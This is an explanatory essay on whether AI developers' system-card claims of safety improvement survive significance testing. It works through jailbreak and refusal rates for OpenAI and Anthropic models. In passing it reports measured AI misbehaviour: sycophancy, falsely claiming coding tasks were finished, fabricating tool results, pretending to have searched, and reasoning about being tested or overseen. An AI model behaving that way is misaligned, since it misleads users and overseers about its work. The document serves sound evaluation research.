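# Claims that a new AI model is safer than its predecessor, made without significance tests

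## What a claim of improvement says and what could make it wrong

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a new AI model to report its safety tests and safeguards. The contents vary. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* covers safeguards, honesty, sabotage, and the model's behaviour when it acts on a computer by itself, among other topics. Developers also use system cards to compare the new model with its predecessor, and often to say that the new one is safer.

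On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims near the top that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter public summary from the same day, contains the same sentence.

In everyday English "significantly" means "by a lot" or "by enough to matter". In statistics a difference is significant if it is larger than chance would often produce between two equally safe models, and such a difference can be tiny. OpenAI uses both senses in the same card. The overview that makes the jailbreak claim also mentions the "significant compute cost" of monitoring, which is the everyday sense. Later, OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than Sol on tests with images but worse on hate, and adds that this regression "is not statistically significant", without giving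 a p-value. So OpenAI uses the everyday sense when it announces an improvement and the statistical sense when it explains away a decline. The jailbreak claim may still be true, and OpenAI does print error margins beside one of the jailbreak tests behind it, but readers can't tell from the word "significantly" alone whether anybody checked the difference against chance.

### How a safety score comes about

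To produce a score, a developer first assembles a set of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reports results on a standard set of requests that a model should refuse and a harder "challenge" set. OpenAI also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as translating a sentence about bombs, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The developer then runs the model on every prompt and collects one or more answers to each.

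Next a grader, usually another language model with written instructions but sometimes a person, decides whether each answer passes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early, related use of a model as grader. A copy of GPT-4 classified each answer using a multiple-choice rubric (a refusal with reasons, a refusal without, or various kinds of harmful content), and OpenAI used the classifications as a training signal. By October 2025, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, language models were also grading the published safety tests. The pass rate is the share of answers that pass, and the failure rate is the share that fail.

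Even this simple fraction depends on whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them, about 1.2%. But it sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 answers, and did not report how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of bad answers, which is closer to what users meet than the share of prompts that produced one.

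Most claims of improvement in the following cases concern one of three qualities. Jailbreak resistance is the easiest to define. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse, and the score is usually the share of such attacks that fail.

Honesty covers several measurements. For Astra, OpenAI counted factual errors in the kinds of conversations users had complained about. It also gave the model coding tasks and checked whether it falsely reported finishing them, and it took away a search tool to see whether the model would admit it could not search.

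Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. OpenAI measured it for GPT-5 with a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and might draw out a bad answer, according to a passage from GPT-5's system card quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

### What chance does to a score

Suppose a model fails 30 prompts out of 1,000, a failure rate of 3%. Those prompts are meant to represent all the prompts of that kind the developer might have written, and a different 1,000 might have produced 25 failures, or 36. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes this variation as the "luck of the draw" from a larger universe of questions.

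The standard error is how much the score would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with a fresh sample of prompts. When each prompt is scored pass or fail, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of prompts. Here that is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97/1000}$, or about 0.54 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 4.1%. If the developer repeated the test many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

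Suppose a newer model fails 20 of a different 1,000 prompts. Its failure rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 points, and the developer could truthfully announce that it had cut failures by a third. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are equally likely to fail and the observed difference is due to chance. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 0.70 points, so the observed gap of one point is 1.43 standard errors. If the null hypothesis were true, the probability of a gap at least this wide in either direction would be about 0.15. This probability is the p-value. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. With 4,000 prompts for each model and the same two failure rates, the p-value would be about 0.004.

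| | 1,000 prompts each | 4,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 3% and 2% | 3% and 2% |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.70 points | 0.35 points |
| 95% interval for the improvement | −0.4 to 2.4 points | 0.3 to 1.7 points |
| p-value | 0.15 | 0.004 |

A p-value of 0.15 does not mean there is a 15% chance that the models are equally safe. Nor does it show that they are equally safe, because a small test will miss real improvements most of the time. Kaur calculates that if a model's harm rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would detect the change about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model, or 4,700 if the test also allows for the possibility that the new model is worse. These figures depend on the assumed harm rates, and a test on which models fail more often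 needs far fewer prompts.

The formula above treats every prompt as a separate draw, and that is often too generous. Writers of attack prompts tend to produce many variants of one template, and a model that resists one variant will probably resist its siblings. Miller, who works at Anthropic, shows the effect on a mathematics test of 2,500 questions that are really 250 problems, each in ten languages. On results from Anthropic's models, the standard error came to 0.86 points with the simple formula and 1.62 points once the calculation allowed for the grouping. In Kaur's illustration for safety prompts, families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 leave a test with the information of less than a third of its nominal size. The 0.54 points of the example would then be about a full point. Anyone who recomputes a published comparison from the rates and the number of prompts alone, without knowing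 the families, should expect the true uncertainty to be wider. (Something pulls the other way when both models answer the same prompts, since a paired comparison usually narrows the margin.)

A score difference reported on its own can mislead because the test may have too few prompts to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The same model may also score differently on the next run, since its answers are partly random. A model card with dozens of metrics will contain some large gaps by chance alone. The developer may have built the test set from prompts that the older model failed, which biases the comparison against that model. The grader may also treat the two models differently, for instance by misreading one model's style of refusal more often than the other's.

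### Safer on the test, safer in use

"Astra is more robust than Sol" can mean that the released model does better on prompts like those in the test, or that it will give users less help with harmful tasks than Sol did. A significance test is relevant only to the first claim.

Kaur lists three requirements for generalising from a test result to real use. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from noise. The prompts must resemble what the model meets in use. Good behaviour on those prompts must also carry over to differently worded requests, since a model can learn to refuse a particular phrasing without becoming any harder to misuse. Error bars help only with the first requirement. When Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some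 difference is to be expected, because the queries came from ordinary use and an attack set ought to look like attacks. Whether the prompts resemble real attacks remains open, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that it built its content-safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly, that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and that it ran the models without the finished product's additional safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* separates measurements of live use from offline tests on prepared conversations, and describes the offline tests as closer to a worst case.

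It can also be unclear what "the model" is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, points out that one product name can cover changing weights, instructions, filters and routing between models. The predecessor can change too. The scores for older models in the Astra card may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released, so they can differ from the scores in those models' own cards. This is a reason to run both models afresh, on the same test at the same time, rather than copy the old score from the old card.

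### From "82% less likely" to patchy error bars

Claims of this form are at least as old as GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said that the company's work had "significantly improved" many safety properties. GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content was 82% lower than GPT-3.5's, and it handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with policy 29% more often. On a public set of prompts that tend to elicit offensive language from models, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's product page gave the first figure as "82% less likely", added that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to give factual answers, and attributed both figures to "our internal evaluations". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* repeats the 82% figure in a sentence that doesn't mention internal evaluations.

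The report's text gives neither a number of prompts nor an interval for the 82%. OpenAI could have supplied them, since it reported for a claim about helpfulness that human raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 0.6 points. If both models answered the same prompts once each, and the 82% is a plain ratio of failures, the smallest whole numbers that fit are 11 failures for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4. Between equally safe models, a split of 13 failures at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. On those assumptions, even the smallest counts support the direction of the claim, but they leave its size uncertain, with a true reduction anywhere from about 17% to 98%. OpenAI's real counts were presumably larger and the range narrower, but the text doesn't show by how much. The toxicity gap also looks too large to be chance, since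 on as few as 1,000 prompts it would be about seven standard errors wide. The 29% could be chance, because nine good answers against seven would also round to 29% more.

Within days of the launch, another test suggested that GPT-4 was less safe than its predecessor. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had earlier asked the older chatbot to write up 100 false narratives, and it had complied with 80. GPT-4 complied with all 100, as Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) reported. A 20-point gap on 100 prompts is also well beyond chance. Both results can be true, because GPT-4 could be better at refusing what OpenAI had listed as disallowed and worse at declining to write fluent propaganda. A significance test on either set of prompts would not have revealed the result on the other.

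In 2024, Miller criticised a "highest number is best" mentality and proposed that developers report the number of questions and the standard error with every score. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, says adoption of such methods "is uneven", and the cards of 2025 and 2026 support this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* claims "significant advances" in reducing made-up facts and sycophancy. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts but none in its table of misbehaviour in simulated office work.

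Anthropic's summaries rely on adjectives to describe changes between models. In June 2026 it described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved", and in September it called Mythos 5.1 a "slight regression" compared with Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. To its credit, the company includes declines as well as gains in its summaries, but a reader cannot tell from "slight" whether the change is small but real or just noise.

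The missing numbers are often basic. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for presenting test results, argues that technical reports present scores without making clear what they leave out. Its format would list the missing fields beside each score. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with both the number of failures and the number of trials.

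## Two refusal rates with error bars: Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and a modest update, Opus 4.1, in August. For the update, it repeated a test of clearly harmful requests, such as asking how to build ransomware or threaten protesters. A harmless response, usually a refusal, counts as a pass. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives pass rates of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Opus 4. Anthropic called the improvements "slight" and concluded that Opus 4.1 "more reliably refuses these violative requests".

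The gain is 1.49 percentage points. It sounds bigger as a 55% cut in failures, from about 27 harmful answers per 1,000 requests to about 12. Anthropic printed a margin beside each score, so a reader can roughly check whether the gain could be due to chance, but it does not define the ± in this table.

### What the ± stands for

The figure after the ± could be one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. Miller, an Anthropic researcher, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses after the score, so a reader following that advice would take 0.29 for a standard error. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo reports that AI developers who draw error bars nearly always draw one standard error, and that most don't label the bars clearly. A bar of one standard error captures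 the true value only about 68% of the time, so anyone who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

Each reading implies a different sample size. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives $n = p(1-p)/SE^2$, where *n* is the number of independent responses.

| | If ± is a standard error | If ± is a 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Responses implied for Opus 4.1 | about 1,460 | about 5,600 |
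| Responses implied for Opus 4 | about 1,440 | about 5,500 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.52 points | 0.26 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0.5 to 2.5 points | 1.0 to 2.0 points |
| p-value | 0.004 | below 0.0000001 |

The margins are more likely to be half-widths of 95% confidence intervals than standard errors. Elsewhere in the same addendum, Anthropic labels the error bars in its charts as 95% confidence intervals. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran each of 93 scripted test cases of long conversations ten times, across ten risk areas, which gives about 93 conversations per area if the cases were spread evenly. On deadly weapons, Opus 4.5 failed 5% (± 4%) of them and Opus 4.1 failed 22% (± 8%). With 93 independent conversations, the half-widths would be 4.4 and 8.4 points and the standard errors 2.3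 and 4.3, so the printed margins fit half-widths. The three other margins in that passage also fit, after rounding. This is good evidence about one table in a later card, but it doesn't prove what Anthropic meant in August.

On either reading, chance would not often produce a gain as large as the one from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, provided the responses were independent.

### Bars that overlap and bars that don't

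Many readers would skip this arithmetic and check whether the two ranges overlap. They don't, since the range for Opus 4.1 starts at 98.47% and the range for Opus 4 ends at 97.70%. If the ranges are 95% intervals and the two scores are independent, the lack of overlap means the difference is significant. If the bars show one standard error, a lack of overlap isn't enough to establish significance, because two such bars of equal length that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16.

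Overlapping error bars also don't show that a difference is insignificant, because 95% bars can overlap by a fair amount while the p-value is still below 0.05. The standard error of a difference is less than the sum of the two separate standard errors. When two equal 95% bars just touch, the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the standard error of the difference is only 1.41 times that of either score. The gap is therefore 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.006, as Arawjo also notes.

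Anthropic may have judged significance by whether the error margins overlap. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which cover a mid-sized and a small model, state whether several differences on its tests of harmful and harmless requests are significant. Three of those differences are small enough that their significance depends on the method used. The p-values below are calculated from the printed scores and margins.

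| Comparison | Scores | Do the ranges overlap? | Anthropic's verdict | p if ± is a standard error | p if ± is a half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, harmless answers to harmful requests | 99.29% (± 0.22%), 98.76% (± 0.29%) | No, by 0.02 points | Significant | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, refusals of harmless requests | 0.02% (± 0.04%), 0.15% (± 0.10%) | Yes, by 0.01 points | Within the margin of error | 0.23 | 0.02 |
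| Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 3.5, harmless answers to harmful requests | 99.38% (± 0.21%), 99.72% (± 0.20%) | Yes, by 0.07 points | Not significant | 0.24 | 0.02 |

An ordinary test of two independent scores would not give all three verdicts on either reading of the ±. Checking whether the ranges overlap does. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would too, if the ± is a standard error and the models failed largely the same prompts. Anthropic does not describe its test. The verdict on Haiku is defensible for another reason. The overall score for Haiku 4.5 averages results with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering, but Haiku 3.5 has no extended thinking. In the default mode alone, the scores are 99.40% and 99.72%, with a p-value of 0.07 on the half-width reading.

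### The same total from different failures

The calculations so far treat the two models as if each had answered its own set of prompts. When both answer the same prompts, a paired comparison can use more of the data. Miller gives the variance of the difference, which is its standard error squared, as

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. If the sample contains many difficult prompts, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. An unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance, so it counts this shared variation twice.

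McNemar's test is the usual paired method for pass-or-fail results. It excludes prompts on which both models pass or both fail, since these show no difference between the models, and uses only the discordant prompts, on which one model passes and the other fails. If the models were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to fail a given discordant prompt. The p-value is the probability that equally safe models would split the discordant prompts at least as unevenly as observed.

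If the two models in the earlier example, with 30 failures for the old one and 20 for the new, had answered the same 1,000 prompts, the result would depend on how many prompts both failed.

| Failures shared by both models | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |

In every row the failure rates are 3% and 2%, a difference of one percentage point. A system card that gives only those rates would look identical in all three cases, even though the evidence ranges from weak to strong. Miller's formula also shows that the evidence is stronger when more failures are shared. The standard error of the difference is 0.71 percentage points with no shared failures and 0.45 with 15.

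Anthropic has found that frontier models' scores on individual questions usually have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests, though those tests measure ability, and refusals may behave differently. If the two Opus models' results had a correlation of 0.3, pairing them by prompt would shrink the margin of error on the gain from 0.52 points to 0.44 on the half-width reading. The correlation could not exceed 0.67 here, because Opus 4 failed more than twice as often as Opus 4.1 and so must have failed on many prompts that Opus 4.1 passed.

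The gain is statistically significant even if the two models never failed on the same prompt, which is the least favourable case. If the error bars are standard errors, which implies the smaller test, Opus 4 failed about 40 times and Opus 4.1 about 18, and a split of 40 to 18 would have a p-value below 0.01. Anthropic could have made this estimate unnecessary by reporting how many prompts each model alone failed. Miller asks developers to report slightly more than that, namely the difference, its standard error and the correlation for every pair of models they compare.

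### Several prompts that are really one

The assumption that responses are independent deserves more suspicion than the meaning of the ±. Variants of one template, or translations of one prompt, form a cluster. Miller corrects the standard error by adding a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_1 d_2$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the scores on the two prompts of a pair, each minus the average score over all prompts. When two related prompts both fail, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both negative, so their product is positive and the standard error grows. If the prompts in a cluster always pass or fail together, the cluster provides only as much information as a single prompt. If the prompts are unrelated, the extra term is about zero.

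The size of the correction varies widely. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51. If Anthropic's margins for the Opus models are half-widths of confidence intervals and ignore clustering, the gain would remain significant unless the true standard errors were almost three times as large as the margins imply. If the margins are standard errors, an increase of half would make the gain no longer significant.

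The addendum partly reveals one kind of clustering, because Anthropic scored each model with and without extended thinking and then averaged the two scores. Opus 4.1 has a margin of 0.46 points without extended thinking and 0.36 with it. If the two results were independent, their average would have a margin of $\sqrt{0.46^2+0.36^2}/2$, or 0.29 points, which is the figure Anthropic printed. The same calculation reproduces the margin for Opus 4. But the two modes probably answered the same prompts, and a request that gets a harmful answer in one mode is more likely to get one in the other, so the printed margins are probably too small. Testing each mode separately avoids this problem. Opus 4.1 gained 1.57 points without extended thinking and 1.39 with it, and the p-values are 0.049 and 0.037 on the less favourable reading, which treats the margins as standard errors. The improvement is narrowly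 significant on that reading and comfortably significant on the other. Templates shared within a mode could still widen the margins, and Anthropic does not publish the number of templates.

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 three months later, it translated the same prompts into five other languages, so each one could appear six times in each of two modes. On this larger test, Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% (± 0.03%) and Opus 4.1 scored 99.14% (± 0.05%), a difference that Anthropic called statistically significant. If the margins were calculated as if all twelve answers to a prompt were independent, but those answers actually always pass or fail together, the true margins would be about 3.5 times as wide. The gap of 0.64 points would still be significant on either reading of the ±.

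The results for long conversations in the same card are harder to interpret. Opus 4.1 failed 13% (± 7%) of those about violent extremism, and Opus 4.5 failed none. Opus 4.1 therefore failed about 12 of 93 conversations, but these were roughly nine test cases run ten times each, so all 12 failures could have come from two cases. Repeating the cases gives a better estimate of how the models behave on those nine, but adds little evidence about how they would respond to other approaches an extremist might take.

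### Scores close to 100%

An interval based on the standard error is reliable only if repeated scores would follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that assumption for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that intervals based on the theorem are adequate for tests with thousands of examples but usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones. They advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

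Error bars are even less reliable for rates close to 0% or 100%, because the bell curve is symmetrical but a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. In the test of harmless requests, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 refused 0.05% (± 0.07%), a range of −0.02% to 0.12%, which includes impossible negative rates. Anthropic gives Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking a refusal rate of 0.00% (± 0.00%), which would imply that the test had ruled out any refusal. The usual formula gives ± 0.00% whenever a test records no refusals, whether it has ten prompts or ten thousand.

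Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives from both main schools of statistics, frequentist and Bayesian. A standard frequentist choice is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96. It never leaves the range from 0% to 100%, and it keeps some width when there are no failures. For no failures in 93 conversations it runs from 0% to 4.0%. A common Bayesian method starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and updates on the results, which gives an upper limit of about 3.8%. If the ten runs of each case always agreed, so that the conversations about extremism amounted to nine independent observations, the Wilson limit would rise to about 30%.

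Using the Wilson interval hardly changes the comparison of Opus 4 with Opus 4.1. With 5,600 responses, the Wilson interval for Opus 4.1 runs from 98.43% to 99.02%, compared with 98.47% to 99.05% from the ordinary formula. The choice of interval makes a difference only in the small specialised tests in the same cards.

A test this close to its ceiling also has little room to measure progress. Opus 4.5 scores 99.78%, so its successor can gain at most 0.22 points, and Anthropic describes the test as "nearing saturation". An unpaired comparison would need about 21,000 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved failure rate. Anthropic therefore planned harder single prompts and put more effort into long conversations, where models still fail often enough to be told apart. It keeps the old test mainly to notice if a new model gets worse.

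### The predecessor's score moved

Anthropic's launch card for Opus 4 reported a score of 98.43% (± 0.30%) on a test of the same name. The 97.27% reported three months later is 1.16 points lower, a drop more than three quarters the size of the gain claimed for Opus 4.1. The drop is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03 if the margins are standard errors and a far smaller one if they are half-widths of confidence intervals.

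Anthropic had changed the test between the two model cards. The launch test covered several languages, but the August version used only English, replaced a small subset of the prompts and added policy areas. Anthropic evidently ran Opus 4 again on the new version, which was the right thing to do. A reader who compared the Opus 4 score in the May card with the Opus 4.1 score in the August card would have found a gain of 0.33 points, with a p-value of at least 0.12. The Opus 4.1 score, 98.76%, happens to match the launch score of Opus 4 with extra safeguards that blocked all its harmful answers about biology, so a reader who used that row would have found no gain.

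Sonnet 4's score also changed, from 98.99% in the launch card to 98.22% in the card for Sonnet 4.5. By the release of Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic was warning that older models' results might differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Anthropic does not say how it picked the new prompts in August. If it added requests because Opus 4 was known to answer them, part of the gap between the two models would come from that choice.

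The switch to English could have affected the results. In English, Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 by 99.29% to 98.76%, a difference that Anthropic called statistically significant. When Anthropic tested the same two models in six languages two months later, the order reversed, with Opus 4.1 at 99.14% and Sonnet 4.5 at 98.87%. Sonnet 4.5 was still ahead in English, but Opus 4.1 was ahead in Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean and Russian. The first result was probably not due to chance, but it applied only to English, as Anthropic had stated in the card, and the significance test did not cover the other five languages. Anthropic left the original Opus 4 out of the six-language table, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.1's gain over Opus 4 would hold outside English.

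## How much a score moves when the same model is tested twice

The scores of Anthropic's older models moved between cards partly because the company had changed the test. A score can also move when a developer tests the same model twice, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.4 Thinking. One of its tests compared the two models on real ChatGPT conversations.

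OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, a method it calls resampling. An automated grader then labelled the new answers for disallowed content and several kinds of deception. From these labels, OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers would break its harassment policy without other safeguards.

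OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 answer again, which makes three rates to compare.

| Rate | Model that wrote the answers | Where it wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Production | GPT-5.4 | In the live product |
| Resample | GPT-5.4 | In OpenAI's test system |
| New model | GPT-5.5 | In OpenAI's test system |

If the test system reproduced the live product perfectly, the two rates for GPT-5.4 would differ only by chance. OpenAI takes the gap as a sign of "meaningful bias" in its estimates.

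GPT-5.5's answers came from the test system, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5.4's answers from the same system. In an invented example, GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 answers in production and in 25 when resampled in the test system, while GPT-5.5 misbehaves in 24. The new model's rate is 40% lower than GPT-5.4's production rate but only 4% lower than its resampled rate.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), read OpenAI's chart as showing rises in pretending to be human and in overconfident answers, but large drops in two other kinds of deception: presenting partial answers as complete and fabricating tool results. Compared with the resample, he thought the result "seems like a wash overall". He based this on his impression of the chart, without a calculation. OpenAI described a mix of higher and lower rates and didn't claim an overall improvement either.

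GPT-5.5 also had a higher rate of fabricated facts. OpenAI suspects that some of these were false positives caused by the software that removes identifying details, and that they may have affected the two models differently. It doesn't explain how, but perhaps the software deletes a name from the user's message, and an answer that mentions the name then looks invented. If false positives are equally common for both models, the difference between the two rates stays about right, but if they are more common for one, they can create a difference by themselves.

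For GPT-5.2, an earlier model, the rate of fabricated facts in production was about 268 per 100,000 answers. Just one extra false positive in every 2,000 answers would raise that rate by nearly a fifth. OpenAI promised to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer that hasn't had time to investigate the flaws in its test should assume the worst until it has done so.

### A model significantly different from itself

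*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a separate paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method and tests whether resampling could predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. One experiment compared GPT-5.2's live conversations with its own resampled ones, using three measures of whether the model behaves as though it is being tested. The last column below is calculated from the paper's rates and sample sizes, treating the conversations as independent.

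| Measure | Live | Resampled | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector takes the conversation for a test | 5.38% of 300,000 | 5.12% of 224,000 | about 4 |
| The model's reasoning reveals that it suspects a test of its alignment | 0.018% of 299,000 | 0.007% of 300,000 | about 4 |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% of 300,000 | 0.076% of 224,000 | about 5 |

All three gaps are statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the model is the same. For their purpose, Williams and colleagues were right to be pleased with these results, because conventional tests gave far higher rates than live use on most of these measures. But the resampled rate is lower every time, so if OpenAI had compared a new model's resampled answers with GPT-5.2's live ones, the comparison would have favored the new model.

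A larger sample would not remove the bias, only make it more statistically significant. A significance test can rule out chance as the explanation for a gap, but it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the system the developer ran it in.

Some gaps were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer its production conversations again and compared the new answers with the live ones. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that their software for generating answers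 differed from the live version, and say they have since fixed this.

Resampling detects large changes better than small ones. It beat a guess of no change in eight of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the method mainly as a check for worrying regressions, which suits its greater accuracy on large changes. The method can't yet support a claim that a new model is slightly safer.

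### Why a model gives different answers to the same prompt

The most familiar reason is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 90% chance of opening its answer with a refusal and a 10% chance of opening with "Sure". At temperature 0.5, the chance of "Sure" falls to about 1.2%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the model should refuse every time.

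Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

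When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab found that differences between runs of a language model mostly don't come from the processor doing many calculations at once and combining them in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation.

The lab traced the problem to batching. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and so the rounding. This shifts the scores of the possible next tokens very slightly. Usually the shift makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that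 token, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

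The fix makes models slower. In a trial with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the lab's work, that was added to SGLang, a program for running language models.

Different wording needn't change a safety score, since a grader would pass two correct descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or type of processors, can significantly alter a model's responses. The score is more likely to change when a model reasons at length before answering, because small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

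### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this variation changes whether a model refuses. Larsen gave four open models 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full help.

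The label changed at least once in 20 answers for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Those 20 answers used different temperatures, but a developer would normally keep the temperature fixed. The table therefore gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
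| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

Some of these changes are between a refusal and partial help, which many tests would not distinguish. Across all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels. That fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as a failure and to 11.4% when he counted it as a pass. The flips were concentrated in borderline requests. Among 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% had unstable labels, while none of the 15 about self-harm did.

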